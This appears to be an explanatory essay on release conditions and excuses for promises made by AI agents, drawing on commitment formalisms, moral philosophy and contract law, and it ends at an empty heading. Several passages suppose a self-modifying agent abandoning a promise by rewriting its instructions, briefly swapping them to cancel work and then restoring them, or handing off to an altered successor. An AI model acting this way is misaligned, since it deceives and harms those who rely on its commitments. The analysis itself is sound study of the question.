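# Built-in release conditions for AI agents' promises under changed circumstances

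## What is a release condition, and why might an AI agent's promise need one?

A release condition is a term in a promise that sets out when the promisor, the party who made the promise, no longer has to keep it. Ordinary contracts contain many such terms. A caterer might promise a wedding dinner unless the venue floods. This exception is an event clause, because a described event triggers it. A tenant might take a flat for two years but be allowed to leave early by paying two months' rent. This payment is an exit fee, a sum fixed in the promise that frees the promisor for any reason once the promisee (the party owed the act) has received it.

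AI agents make promises too. An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. It may book rooms, move money, run software or hire other agents. Unlike the caterer, it may also be able to escape a promise that has become burdensome by editing its own instructions or handing its work to an altered successor. A stated release condition might make the agent less likely to do this, but it might also give the agent an acceptable excuse to abandon the work.

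Suppose that agent B has paid agent A to run a data job every night for 90 days. Partway through, A learns what the remaining work will cost it. Nobody could know this cost when A made the promise, and any value from 0 to 100 was equally likely. The remaining work is worth 70 to B, in the same units. In 70% of cases, then, the work is worth more to B than it costs A. In the other 30%, it costs A more than it is worth to B, by 15 on average. Because A has already been paid, it would save money by stopping whenever the remaining work costs anything at all.

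### The parts of a promise

Computer scientists who study systems of many interacting agents formally represent promises as commitments, with the promisor called the debtor and the promisee the creditor. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) write a commitment as six items, ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩. Promisor x owes promisee y the act α once condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless the release term ρ frees x. A's promise to B fills in the six items as follows.

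| Part | Symbol | In the data-job promise |
|---|---|---|
| Promisor | x | A |
| Promisee | y | B |
| Triggering condition | φ | the day's data has arrived |
| Promised act | α | run the job |
| Time window | δ | the same night, for 90 nights |
| Release term | ρ | empty, unless A and B write one |

The first two slots specify who owes the job to whom. Because A owes it to B in particular, B can release A from the promise, but a bystander can't.

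The triggering condition determines when the duty takes effect. *Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith) treats a commitment as conditional before its trigger and "detached" afterwards. A promisor who cancels a detached commitment violates it, whereas cancelling a conditional commitment only terminates it. Triggers and release terms are easy to confuse because both can begin with "if". A trigger such as "if the data arrives" delays the duty until something happens, while a release term such as "unless the data centre burns down" removes a duty that A already has.

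The wording of a promise affects whether an agent can still keep it after circumstances change. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) has agents commit to conditions rather than actions. For example, agent A would promise that the finished output will exist by morning, rather than promise to run the job. If A loses its servers, it can no longer run the job on them, but it can still deliver the finished output if it can hire someone else. The deadline prevents A from delaying indefinitely while claiming that it will eventually do the job.

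Release conditions deal with changed circumstances, so they cannot repair a promise that was empty when it was made. Tang and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that promises a reminder tomorrow although it will not run again until the user writes.

Singh treats the terms for revoking a commitment as no less important than the terms for satisfying it. An earlier version of Singh's scheme gave every commitment a cancellation clause, a logical condition under which the promisor could withdraw. A clause set to "false" made the commitment irrevocable, and one set to "true" let the promisor drop it at will. Singh placed most of the interesting cases between these two, such as a commitment that the promisor may cancel only if a second, linked commitment has been cancelled too. The 1999 version moves these clauses into the policies of the agents' group. It also makes the group a formal part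 of every commitment, as the source of the applicable norms and the court of appeals for disputes. Tang and colleagues' six items do not include such a body. A promise with an event clause probably needs one, since A and B may disagree about whether the event took place.

### Five ways a promise can end

If A runs the job for all 90 nights, the promise ends by performance. If B tells A on night 40 that it no longer needs the job, the promise ends because B, the promisee, has released A. If the data centre burns down and the promise contains an event clause covering its loss, the release condition ends A's duty without anyone's further consent.

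If the same fire happened but the promise had no such clause, A might stop work, B might complain, and a court or some other judge might rule afterwards that A owed nothing more. This kind of release is called an excuse. Contract law recognises several excuses, including impracticability, where an unexpected event has made performance impossible or extremely burdensome. If A stops and no excuse applies, A has breached the promise.

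A release condition and an excuse can cover the same fire, but A and B write the condition themselves beforehand, while a judge decides whether to grant an excuse after someone has suffered the loss. Because A and B agree on the condition before either knows whether there will be a fire, B can ask for a lower price in return for bearing the risk. Two software agents that deal with each other at machine speed may have no judge, or may get a ruling only long after A had to choose what to do that night.

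Existing software tends to make fewer distinctions. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a formal framework for AI agents with limited resources, ends every contract in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. "Terminated" means the contract was cancelled externally, regardless of the agent's progress. The definition doesn't specify who cancelled it or by what right, so B's willing release of A and a stranger's interference could both be logged as "terminated".

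The missing piece is standing, a person's or agent's authority to release a particular promise. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, give the standard case, in which an office assistant has promised Alice to book a room and a colleague tells it not to bother. By their definition, the people with standing are Alice, anyone she has named to decide about the promise, and anyone the policy of the assistant's operator authorises. Standing does not depend on rank, so Alice's manager lacks it by default, while a junior colleague whom Alice left in charge has it. Similarly, whoever administers A's servers may be able to switch A off without having any authority to release it from what it owes B.

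Wei and colleagues point out that a coworker needs no standing to tell the assistant that the room is closed on Friday, because the remark is evidence rather than a release, and that the assistant should check it before dropping the promise. An event clause makes this kind of evidence much more important. If the promise contains one, A can stop without asking B when the event happens, so the dispute is about whether the data centre really burned down rather than who may release A.

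### When the promisor can rewrite itself

Self-modification means an agent changing its own goals, memory, instructions or weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), or handing over to a changed successor. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models two forms of it. At each step the agent chooses an action, and also chooses either its next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the utility function it will use to score future outcomes. In the paper's example, an agent rewarded for winning at chess discovers that its text interface accepts a command that resets its utility function to a constant 1. After the reset, the agent scores every position as perfect, so it has no need to play chess.

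A could treat its promise the same way, by deleting the line of its instructions that tells it to run B's job. How easily an outsider would notice depends on what A changes. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) rates an agent's written self-description as the easiest layer to inspect and its weights as the hardest.

Whether A would do this is a question about reflective stability. A disposition is reflectively stable if an agent able to change it would choose to keep it. The Alignment Forum's entry on *reflective stability* contrasts two simple agents. One wants only paperclips and will build only successors that want the same, so its goal is stable. The other is a satisficer, which accepts any option that is good enough. It would build another satisficer, but it might also build a maximiser if it expected good enough results. It may therefore give up satisficing without having anything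 against it. Similarly, an agent could be sincere about keeping its promises and still not mind having a successor that keeps none.

An old argument should reassure B. An agent that wants something now can expect to get less of it if its future self wants something else, so it has reason not to change its goals. Everitt and colleagues proved a version of this and concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of modifying itself and judges them by its current utility function.

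However, the argument protects goals, and keeping a promise need not be among A's goals. Goal preservation helps B if A cares about keeping its word for its own sake, but not if A cares about profit and keeps its word because that usually pays. When a profit-seeking A learns that the remaining work will cost 95, its stable interest in profit is a reason to stop keeping promises, unless it expects to lose more than 95 in future business. B also can't assume that an agent that started out with the right goals will keep them. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, a theoretical analysis from 2020, drops the assumption of a perfect optimiser and finds that an agent's alignment can then deteriorate exponentially as it modifies itself, although inaccurate knowledge did not lead to future misalignment in that model.

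B can observe very little of this. A could just as easily say "I will run the job for 90 nights" whether it is stable or unstable. A self-modifying agent may also have changed by night 60, so its bare promise on night 1 is weak evidence of what it will do then.

When the promisor is human, the threat of a lawsuit makes up some of the deficit. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, note that the law does not generally recognise an AI agent as a person who must answer for a breach, although the people or companies behind it may remain liable. Even a legal duty would not by itself give the agent a reason to care. It may also be unclear which agent owes the job. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, asks whether an agent whose memory moves to new hardware is still the same agent, and which of two copies is the original, and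 lists both as long-term research questions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes, as future work, a procedure for transferring active contracts to an agent's updated version with the cryptographic consent of every party.

### Too rigid or too loose

If words are weak evidence, one remedy is to make the promise impossible to break. Ciliberto and colleagues come close with a design in which an agent can act on whatever the contract covers only through a gatekeeper program, the Airlock. Every request must carry a machine-checkable proof that the action stays within the agreed limits, so the limits hold whatever the agent's goals are and however it has changed itself. This doesn't fully protect B, because the Airlock can block a forbidden action but cannot make an idle agent work. The agent's incentive to finish is money that the Airlock holds until the agent proves the job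 complete. That incentive doesn't help B, who has already paid.

Even this contract has release conditions. In the worked example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa, with a budget of 2,000 euros and another 300 held back as the fee. If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the contract ends and the family gets the 300 euros back. Ciliberto and colleagues also warn that an enforceable agreement may differ from the one the parties had in mind. For example, a contract might require a flight and a hotel but not require their dates to match. Strict enforcement would then produce a useless trip that provably meets the contract's terms.

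*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe the actor will follow through. The paper says such commitments help agents cooperate when they have little trust in each other, but warns that they can also prevent recourse in high-stakes situations. Its example is the Soviet "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership were incapacitated, with little chance of an override once triggered. The paper also describes an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003, killing both people aboard. The operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system instead, so the option to override may not be enough to prevent harm.

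If A performs whatever the cost, A and B together gain 20 on average, which is B's 70 less an average cost of 50. If A performed only when the cost was below 70, they would gain 24.5 on average. If A stops whenever stopping saves it money, they gain nothing. On these numbers, a promise with no release condition loses 4.5 of the possible gain, much less than the 24.5 lost when a badly drafted condition lets A stop whenever that saves it money.

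But the figure of 20 assumes that A keeps the rigid promise. If keeping it becomes very burdensome, A might instead rewrite itself to remove its disposition to keep promises. B would still lose the job, perhaps without warning, and everyone else to whom A owes something would depend on an agent without that disposition. Release conditions give A a legitimate way out of one promise in the hope that it will keep the rest. That hope rests on a conjecture about how agents behave under pressure, which we can't settle by arithmetic.

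The opposite fear is that A will use any exit it has. Hammond and colleagues want AI systems that keep their commitments when circumstances change but can also renegotiate them, fairly and transparently, when necessary. Both goals are reasonable, but the question of who decides what is necessary puts them in tension. A clause that frees A "if performance becomes unreasonable" is barely distinguishable from Singh's cancellation clause set to "true" when A is the judge of what is unreasonable.

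## Must a promise be kept when circumstances have changed?

Many moral philosophers have thought that every promise contains, whether or not anyone says so, something like a clause that frees the promisor "if performance becomes unreasonable," even though such a clause looks too loose to write down.

### Unstated conditions

The Roman Stoic Seneca wrote in book IV of *On Benefits* (around AD 60) that each promise carries unspoken conditions: if I can, if I ought to, and if things are still as they were. He would go out to dinner in the cold because he had promised to, but not in a snowstorm, and he would stand surety for a friend, but not for an uncertain amount.

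Cicero had reached a similar view a century earlier. He wrote in *On Duties* (44 BC) that an advocate who has agreed to appear for someone may stay at home if his own son then falls gravely ill, and that the client would be wrong to complain. He also thought that a person need not keep a promise if keeping it would harm him more than it would help the promisee. Under this rule, in the data-job example, where the remaining work is worth 70 to B, A could stop whenever the work would cost it more than 70.

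In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas used Seneca's view to argue in the *Summa Theologiae* that someone who promises sincerely, but later fails to perform because people or affairs have changed, is not to blame. Such a person has not lied, because he said what he intended, and has not broken faith, because the conditions he rightly took for granted no longer hold. The same idea later passed into contract law and treaty law.

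Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) lists the conditions under which ordinary moral opinion clearly treats a promise as binding, including that keeping it would not demand a disproportionate sacrifice from the promisor and that circumstances have not materially changed. He thought that when one of these conditions fails, thoughtful people stop agreeing about whether the promise binds, but he did not conclude that it lapses.

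W. D. Ross explained the same cases without a hidden clause. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), he argued that a promise creates a prima facie duty, which settles what to do unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the appointment to help the victims of an accident, but the duty to the friend remains. Ross thought the promisor would feel compunction and have a duty to make it up to the friend somehow.

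Seneca and Ross would both let the promisor go to the accident, and they disagree mainly about what the promisor owes afterwards. Suppose A learns that the remaining work will cost 95 and justifiably stops. If an unstated condition has ended the promise, A owes B no apology or compensation. A may still have to warn B, but only because of a general duty not to let others be harmed by relying on it. If the promise still counts but has been outweighed, A owes B the warning because of the promise itself. A probably also owes B an apology and some compensation for the loss of work worth 70, though some philosophers deny that payment can replace performance.

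Whether A must compensate B also affects how much A gains by exaggerating. If the remaining work costs 72, A saves 72 by stopping when the promise has lapsed, but only 2 when it has to compensate B for a loss of 70. This problem is hard to see in Seneca's examples because they are mostly favours that nobody has paid for.

A written release condition lets A and B settle the matter themselves. They can agree that a fire frees A with nothing more to pay, or that it frees A only if A warns B the same day and refunds part of the price. They can also exclude unstated conditions by having A promise to run the job "come what may". If Ross is right, though, no wording can ensure that a weightier duty never arises.

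### Keeping one's word out of self-interest

None of this gives an agent that doesn't care about morality a reason to keep its word. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) tried to show that such an agent should still often do so. He deliberately wrote about "assurances," which are more than statements of intention but lack the moral weight of promises.

Gauthier starts from a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will ripen next week and a neighbour's a week after that. Each does better if they harvest both fields together. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, doesn't care about the neighbour, and has no reputation to protect. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer would only lose by helping in return. The neighbour sees this and refuses to help, so both harvest alone. The farmer is in much the same position as A, which is paid before it does the work.

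Gauthier supposes that the farmer is a poor deceiver and the neighbour a good judge of sincerity, so the farmer needs to give a sincere assurance. But nobody can sincerely say that they will do something if they expect to have sufficient reason not to. Someone who always picks the action with the best consequences from that moment on can't give the assurance, and so loses the neighbour's help. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by everything it brings about, including the offers it makes possible.

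This can't mean that every assurance binds, so Gauthier needs a rule for telling which do, and he bases it on intentional compatibility. An action is intentionally compatible with a person's earlier actions if they could have done those while intending to do this one. Staying at home is compatible with having bought a plane ticket, since people can buy tickets they don't mean to use, but refusing to help the neighbour is not compatible with having sincerely assured them of help.

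One simple rule is to choose the best action compatible with everything one has done before. Gauthier rejects this rule because it would require people to keep foolish promises. For example, someone might promise to meet a friend tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that they need the time to prepare for a very important interview. The friend would hardly mind if they didn't come, but the rule would still require them to go, which Gauthier thinks is plainly irrational.

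An obvious repair is to require compatibility only with one's earlier *rational* actions. This releases the person who made the foolish promise, but it also releases people from many promises they should keep. Gauthier imagines a buyer who offers 100 dollars for something when they should have known that the seller would take 50. If the buyer already has the object and the seller can neither make them pay nor damage their reputation, the buyer can reason that the offer wasn't rational and pay nothing. A seller who knew the buyer thought this way would refuse to deal, and the buyer would lose a purchase worth making even at 100 dollars.

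Under Gauthier's final test, it is rational to honour an assurance if and only if, at the time of performance, you expect honouring it to leave you better off than if you had given no assurance. Whether a better assurance was available doesn't matter. If the object is worth 120 dollars to the buyer, they should pay the 100 they offered, because that leaves them 20 dollars better off than making no offer. It makes no difference that they would have gained 70 dollars by offering 50, or that they would gain 120 by not paying. The person with the interview would have done better to promise nothing, so they may stay at home.

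A promise that fails the test no longer restricts whoever made it, so they should do what is now best. That may still be to keep the promise, for instance to protect their reputation.

### When the cost turns out to be high

In a footnote, Gauthier sets aside cases where the situation differs significantly from what the agent reasonably anticipated. But he does consider known risks that turn out badly. A faces such a risk, having known that the remaining work could cost anything from 0 to 100.

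In Gauthier's example, mutual help gives the farmer an 80% chance of a result of 8 and a 20% chance of 0. Without the neighbour's help, the farmer gets 5. Giving an assurance looks worthwhile, because the expected result is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is more than 5. But if the farmer is unlucky, honouring the assurance brings 0 rather than 5, and under the test the farmer need not honour it. The farmer can foresee this, so the only assurance he can sincerely give is "I will help you if it doesn't turn out badly for me."

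Refusing to help is worth 9 to the neighbour. An unconditional assurance would be worth 10, but the conditional one is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the neighbour refuses and the farmer gets 5. The farmer's implicit exit has prevented a deal that would have benefited both of them on average.

The same thing happens to A and B. Suppose 60 of the price B has paid is for the remaining work, and nothing else, such as future business, is at stake.

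| Cost of the remaining work | A's result if it performs | A's result had it promised nothing | A's result if it stops and keeps the money | Gauthier's test | Cicero's comparison of costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +20 | 0 | +60 | Perform | Perform |
| 65 | −5 | 0 | +60 | May stop | Perform |
| 95 | −35 | 0 | +60 | May stop | May stop |

If the work costs A 40, A should do it even though stopping would save money. If it costs 65, A may stop under Gauthier's test, even though the work is worth 70 to B, because the test doesn't include B's loss.

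If B understands how A thinks, it won't buy, because it would pay 60 for an average value of 42, given that A completes the work only 60% of the time. A lower price doesn't help, because A would then stop at a lower cost. At a price of 30, for example, B would get work worth 21 on average.

A refund would solve this. If A promises either to do the work or to return the 60, it never ends up worse off than if it had promised nothing. A refund leaves A even, and the detailed version of Gauthier's test counts a tie in favour of keeping one's word. B ends up paying only when it gets the work. On average B gains 6 and A gains 18, for a total of 24, which is close to the 24.5 they would gain if A performed exactly when the work was worth more than it cost. An exit can therefore make a promise easier to rely on, at least when it comes with a suitable payment and the promisor follows Gauthier's test.

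Gauthier proposes that the agent adopt a general policy of giving and honouring assurances, and test the policy as a whole. If the farmer faced the risky harvest ten times with average luck, honouring every assurance would bring 64 rather than 50. Even in an unlucky year, the farmer would be better off than without the policy. Similarly, if A always performed at a price of 60, it would make an average profit of 10 per job, so four average jobs would more than cover a loss of 35.

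Gauthier argues that no rational agent could sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, because carrying it out would harm the agent more than the whole policy of making threats could ever benefit it. The same reasoning rules out promises that might ruin the promisor. A promisee dealing with a rational agent should therefore expect its promises to have an unstated release condition for disasters.

### The toxin puzzle

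The test has a strange consequence in a case from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. If you have it, the money will be in your account before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't drink.

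Planning to intend to drink and then change your mind doesn't work, because if that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink. Kavka also rules out outside incentives, such as promising someone who would never release you that you will drink the toxin. He concludes that we can't form intentions at will. Reasons for acting constrain what we can intend, just as evidence constrains what we can believe, and you will have no reason to drink tomorrow afternoon.

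Gauthier argues that you should drink the toxin. A million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither, so the intention passes his test. He points out that it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if the billionaire would accept that as proof of your intention. Deciding to drink gets you the same money without the bad night.

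Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, states the principle behind this answer: if it is rational to intend an action in the circumstances you expect, it is rational to do it if those circumstances arise. So the principle gives you no reason to drink if you learn in the morning that the toxin is deadly. Levy argues that Gauthier's defence fails even without such surprises, because it doesn't rule out that the intention is rational and the drinking is not.

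A promise paid for in advance resembles the toxin offer, because the promisor is paid for its apparent intention and must do the job later. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* uses Michael Bratman's term "autonomous benefits" for what someone gains by forming an intention rather than by carrying it out. But the billionaire loses nothing if you pour the toxin away, whereas B loses the work it paid for. So one can think it silly to drink the toxin and still think A owes B the job.

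Bratman, in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999), rejects Gauthier's answer but wants to explain why people should stick to some plans when they are tempted to drop them. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe his solution as a no-regret condition, under which you should stick with a resolution if you would later be glad you had kept it and would regret dropping it. Someone who has resolved to stop after one glass of wine may meet this condition, since they will probably regret the second glass tomorrow. Someone who already has the million dollars doesn't meet it, because they won't regret leaving the toxin undrunk. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking?*, also finds a solution to the puzzle based on future regret particularly compelling.

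Alberts writes in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman finds the opposing "resolution" theory too restrictive because it stops people from changing their choices when their ranking of the options changes. The MIT notes compare someone who follows that theory to a machine locked into its plan. This might be an advantage for B, which wants a machine to finish a job.

Gauthier replies to Bratman that people who won't drink don't get the million. In the harvest story, the farmer who retires to Florida wouldn't regret leaving the neighbour to work alone, so the no-regret condition wouldn't help the farmer give a sincere assurance. The condition wouldn't protect B either, unless A cared about B or expected to lose business.

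But Bratman does identify a difference between plans and promises. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), he considers the idea that a person's earlier self strikes a bargain with their later self, and objects that the earlier self is no longer around to respond if the later self doesn't deliver. By contrast, B will still be around on night 60 and can complain, demand its money back or warn other customers.

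### Can it be rational to break a promise you were right to make?

In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Derek Parfit answered an earlier version of Gauthier's view, on which an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interest. Parfit accepted that it may be in our interest to become trustworthy, but denied that this makes it rational to keep every promise.

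Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make the other a slave. The victim's best defence is to become someone who ignores threats, and this works until the bomber, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless the victim hands over a coconut. It was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but Parfit thinks it would be crazy to refuse to hand over the coconut and die.

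Gauthier had revised his view to deal with such cases. On the revised view, a disposition no longer justifies an act once the agent knows that having the disposition has made their life go worse. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats has already saved the victim's life once, so the disposition has been beneficial overall, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Even then, it seems crazy to refuse to hand over the coconut.

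One could say instead that a disposition justifies actions only while it remains worth having. That handles the coconut example, but it weakens the reason to keep promises because, as Parfit points out, it would often benefit us to lose our trustworthiness "for just long enough to break our promise". Gauthier's 1994 test also counts past benefits, such as the object the buyer has already received, so Parfit's objection applies to it too.

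In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier replies to an unnamed objector who, he says, might be Parfit. He thinks the objector wrongly treats rational action like true belief. A useful belief can be false, because its truth doesn't depend on how we arrived at it. Gauthier denies that actions have a similar independent standard, and holds that a rational action is one we would choose by deliberating in the best way. Parfit answers that it can't be rational to do something crazy merely because the disposition behind it is useful. His answer seems right about the coconut, but it is less obviously right about a buyer who still has the object and is still better off after paying for it.

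B needs to know whether A will still be disposed to keep its promises when the work is due, and that doesn't depend on what "rational" means. Parfit's remark about losing this disposition briefly is much more worrying for software agents than for people. People can't usually stop being honest for an afternoon, but a software agent might be able to load different instructions, cancel the job and then restore the old ones.

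MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, develops this into what he calls the reversion problem. Suppose an agent adopts Gauthier's way of deliberating because others will then cooperate with it. Once they have, the agent gains nothing more by deliberating that way and would do better to revert to pursuing its own advantage directly. Others can foresee this, so they won't cooperate in the first place.

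Gauthier replied in correspondence that an agent whose commitments would revert never had the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that its commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks that the way of deliberating Gauthier describes is also liable to revert. The agent still has its original desires after making the promise, and once the other side has acted, those desires give it reason to adopt a different disposition.

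MacIntosh also argues that the 1994 theory is incoherent. Suppose an agent could prevent an attack by having itself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate. The theory requires the brainwashing, because the agent would otherwise do worse, but also forbids it, because the resulting intention is irrational under the theory. The same problem affects promises that may turn out badly, such as the one in the risky harvest example. Parfit could accept the brainwashing without contradiction, since he thinks it can be rational to make oneself irrational. Gauthier can't easily give that answer, because avoiding it was one of the main aims of his theory.

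### If the agent can rewrite itself

MacIntosh's solution is to change one's desires before making the commitment. An agent that would benefit from being trusted should come to care more about keeping this kind of promise than about its original goals. It then has no reason to revert, because breaking the promise would frustrate what it now wants. MacIntosh acknowledges that many philosophers would call this bad faith, but argues that their view leads to contradictions. He imagines people using a hypnotist or a pill to change their desires, but argues that a fully rational agent's desires would change without such help.

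An AI agent that can edit its own goals doesn't need the hypnotist to change them. This ability complicates the argument that an agent has reason to preserve whatever goals it has. If others can read A's goals and will pay only an agent that cares about its promises, a profit-seeking A has reason to change its goals before it signs. Once A cares about its promises, it has reason to keep caring about them, which benefits B.

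The new goal could include a release condition. In MacIntosh's examples, the agent keeps most of its old desires and adds an exception for the particular case it has committed itself to, rather than coming to value commitment above everything. Similarly, A could adopt the goal of running B's job unless the data centre burns down. But if it adopted the goal of running the job whatever happened, it would continue at a cost of 95, even though Cicero would let it stop, as would Gauthier's test for a single promise.

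Gauthier's test is useful here even if A doesn't change its goals. Rewriting oneself is also an action, and A could not have sincerely promised to do the job while intending to rewrite itself to avoid doing it. So as long as A uses the test, it won't rewrite itself to escape a promise that still leaves it better off than if it had promised nothing. If a promise fails the test, A can stop openly and doesn't need to rewrite itself. But A could still abandon the test itself. If the work costs 40, A would be 40 better off abandoning the test and stopping work, which is the temptation that Parfit and MacIntosh describe.

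The test would also make a poor release condition in a contract. It depends on what the remaining work will cost A and on how A would have fared had it promised nothing, perhaps by taking other jobs it turned down, and B can't observe either. B may be able to check whether a data centre has burned down, but if A says the promise has turned out to be foolish, B has little to go on except A's word, and A saves money by stopping.

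## When does contract law excuse a promise after circumstances change?

Judges rarely release anyone from a contract because it has turned out to be a bad bargain. English judges once refused to do so even after a disaster. In *Paradine v. Jane* (1647), a tenant still had to pay his rent after an enemy army drove him off the land, because he could have written an exception into the lease. Modern courts are more forgiving, but they look for an outside event, such as a fire or a change in the law, which B could check.

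### A burnt music hall and a missing procession

The modern law begins with *Taylor v. Caldwell* (1863). Taylor had hired the Surrey Music Hall in London for four concerts at £100 a day, but the hall burned down six days before the first one, through nobody's fault. Taylor sued Caldwell for what he had spent on advertising and preparations.

Mr Justice Blackburn accepted the old rule that someone who promises unconditionally must perform or pay damages, even if performance becomes impossible. But he held that this promise had an unstated condition. Both sides must have known from the start that there could be no concerts without a hall, and most people making such a contract would have agreed, if asked, that a fire should end it. The court therefore excused them both, so Taylor paid no rent and Caldwell paid nothing towards the wasted advertising.

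The contract contained the words "God's will permitting", which Caldwell's lawyer said covered the whole agreement, but Blackburn did not rely on them in his decision.

Lawyers call this excuse impossibility, and it depends heavily on what the promisor agreed to do. Alexander, in *Excusing Performance of Contractual Obligations*, explains that the loss of a supplier can end a contract that names that supplier, but will generally not end one that names no supplier. Similarly, a fire at a data centre could excuse A if it had promised to use that data centre, but probably not if it had promised only the finished output.

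Frustration of purpose covers promises that people can still keep but that have lost their point. In the Court of Appeal's *Krell v. Henry* (1903), Henry agreed to pay £75 to use a flat in Pall Mall on two days in June 1902, when Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass its windows. The King fell ill, the processions didn't take place on those days, and Krell, the flat's owner, sued for the unpaid £50. The letters that made up the contract didn't mention the coronation, but a notice in the window had advertised the view. The court held that both men had treated the processions as the foundation of the contract, so Henry owed nothing more.

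Lord Justice Vaughan Williams contrasted Henry with a passenger who hires a cab to Epsom at a high price on Derby Day. If the race is cancelled, the passenger must still pay, because any other cab would have done as well and the race was only the passenger's own reason for going. *Frustration of Contractual Purpose* (Weiskopf, 1996) therefore reads *Krell* narrowly, as a case in which Krell had offered rooms for watching a procession and could no longer supply them. The same three judges refused to excuse a man who had hired a steamboat to watch the coronation's naval display, even though the written contract mentioned the display.

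In the data-job example, frustration would usually help B, which is paying, and impossibility would help A. Suppose B wants the nightly job in order to forecast ticket sales for a festival, and the organisers cancel the festival. If A sells the same computing to anyone, B is like the passenger in the cab and has no excuse.

### The American test

American courts went further by accepting that very high cost, like impossibility, can excuse a promise. This excuse is called impracticability. In *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (1916), builders had promised to take all the gravel they needed for a bridge from the plaintiff's land. Some of the gravel lay under water, and digging it out would have cost more than ten times the usual amount. The Supreme Court of California excused the builders from taking the underwater gravel. English judges have not adopted impracticability, and Alexander finds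 no clear English decision that ends a contract on this ground alone.

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law by a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, covers impracticability in section 261 and frustration of purpose in section 265. Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which applies to sales of goods, has a similar rule for sellers. Under all three, a party seeking release has to show that:

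- an event occurred after the parties made the contract;
- the contract rested on a basic assumption that this event would not occur;
- the party did not cause the event;
- the party had not taken on the risk of it; and
- the event made performance impracticable, or destroyed most of the contract's point.

The gravel case wouldn't satisfy the first requirement, since the water was there before the contract was made. A separate section of the Restatement covers obstacles that already exist at that point.

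Both parties must have made the "basic assumption." Dagan and Somech (2021) argue in *When Contract's Basic Assumptions Fail* that contracting parties don't share assumptions about each other's profits. A factory may therefore have an excuse if the state bans its work, but probably not if new safety rules merely make the work more expensive.

There is some disagreement about whether an event the parties could have foreseen can excuse a promise. Alexander describes American law as requiring the event to be unforeseeable. Some judges treat foreseeability only as evidence of who accepted the risk, since people often leave known risks out of a contract when they can't agree about them or are too busy. The second approach seems better suited to software. A language model can take a few seconds to list hundreds of things that might go wrong, so requiring events to be unforeseeable would leave it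 with almost no excuses.

The requirement about fault stops a promisor from relying on an event that it brought about, which lawyers call self-induced frustration.

A party can take on a risk without mentioning it. In *Publicker Industries v. Union Carbide* (1975), which Alexander discusses, the contract adjusted the price of a chemical as costs rose. The court took this as evidence that the parties had thought about rising costs and had left the seller to bear any further increase. The wording of a promise also affects who bears the risk. In *Brexit Frustration*, Gibbs-Kneller contrasts an absolute promise to obtain an export licence with a sale "subject to" a licence, which requires only reasonable efforts to get one. A seller who made the absolute promise is liable if the authorities refuse.

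Neither the Restatement nor the Code specifies how large a cost increase must be to excuse a promise. In *ALCOA v. Essex* (1980), a court gave relief to an aluminium producer facing more than $60 million in extra costs. This is one of very few cases in which cost alone was enough, and Weiskopf reports that later courts have strongly criticised it.

The table applies the test to a fire at A's data centre and to the discovery that the remaining work will cost A 95.

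| Requirement | The data centre burns down | The work turns out to cost 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Later event | Yes | Doubtful, since A has only learned what the cost is |
| Basic assumption | Probably, if both expected A to use that data centre | No, since both knew that the cost could reach 100 |
| No fault | Depends on how the fire began | Probably |
| Risk not assumed | Yes, unless A promised to perform "come what may" | No, since A accepted a fixed price |
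| Severe effect | Only if other machines are unavailable or extremely expensive | Doubtful, since 95 is less than twice the average cost |

A court would almost certainly hold A to its promise if A cited the cost as its excuse, even though Cicero and Gauthier's test would both release A.

### How often do these claims succeed?

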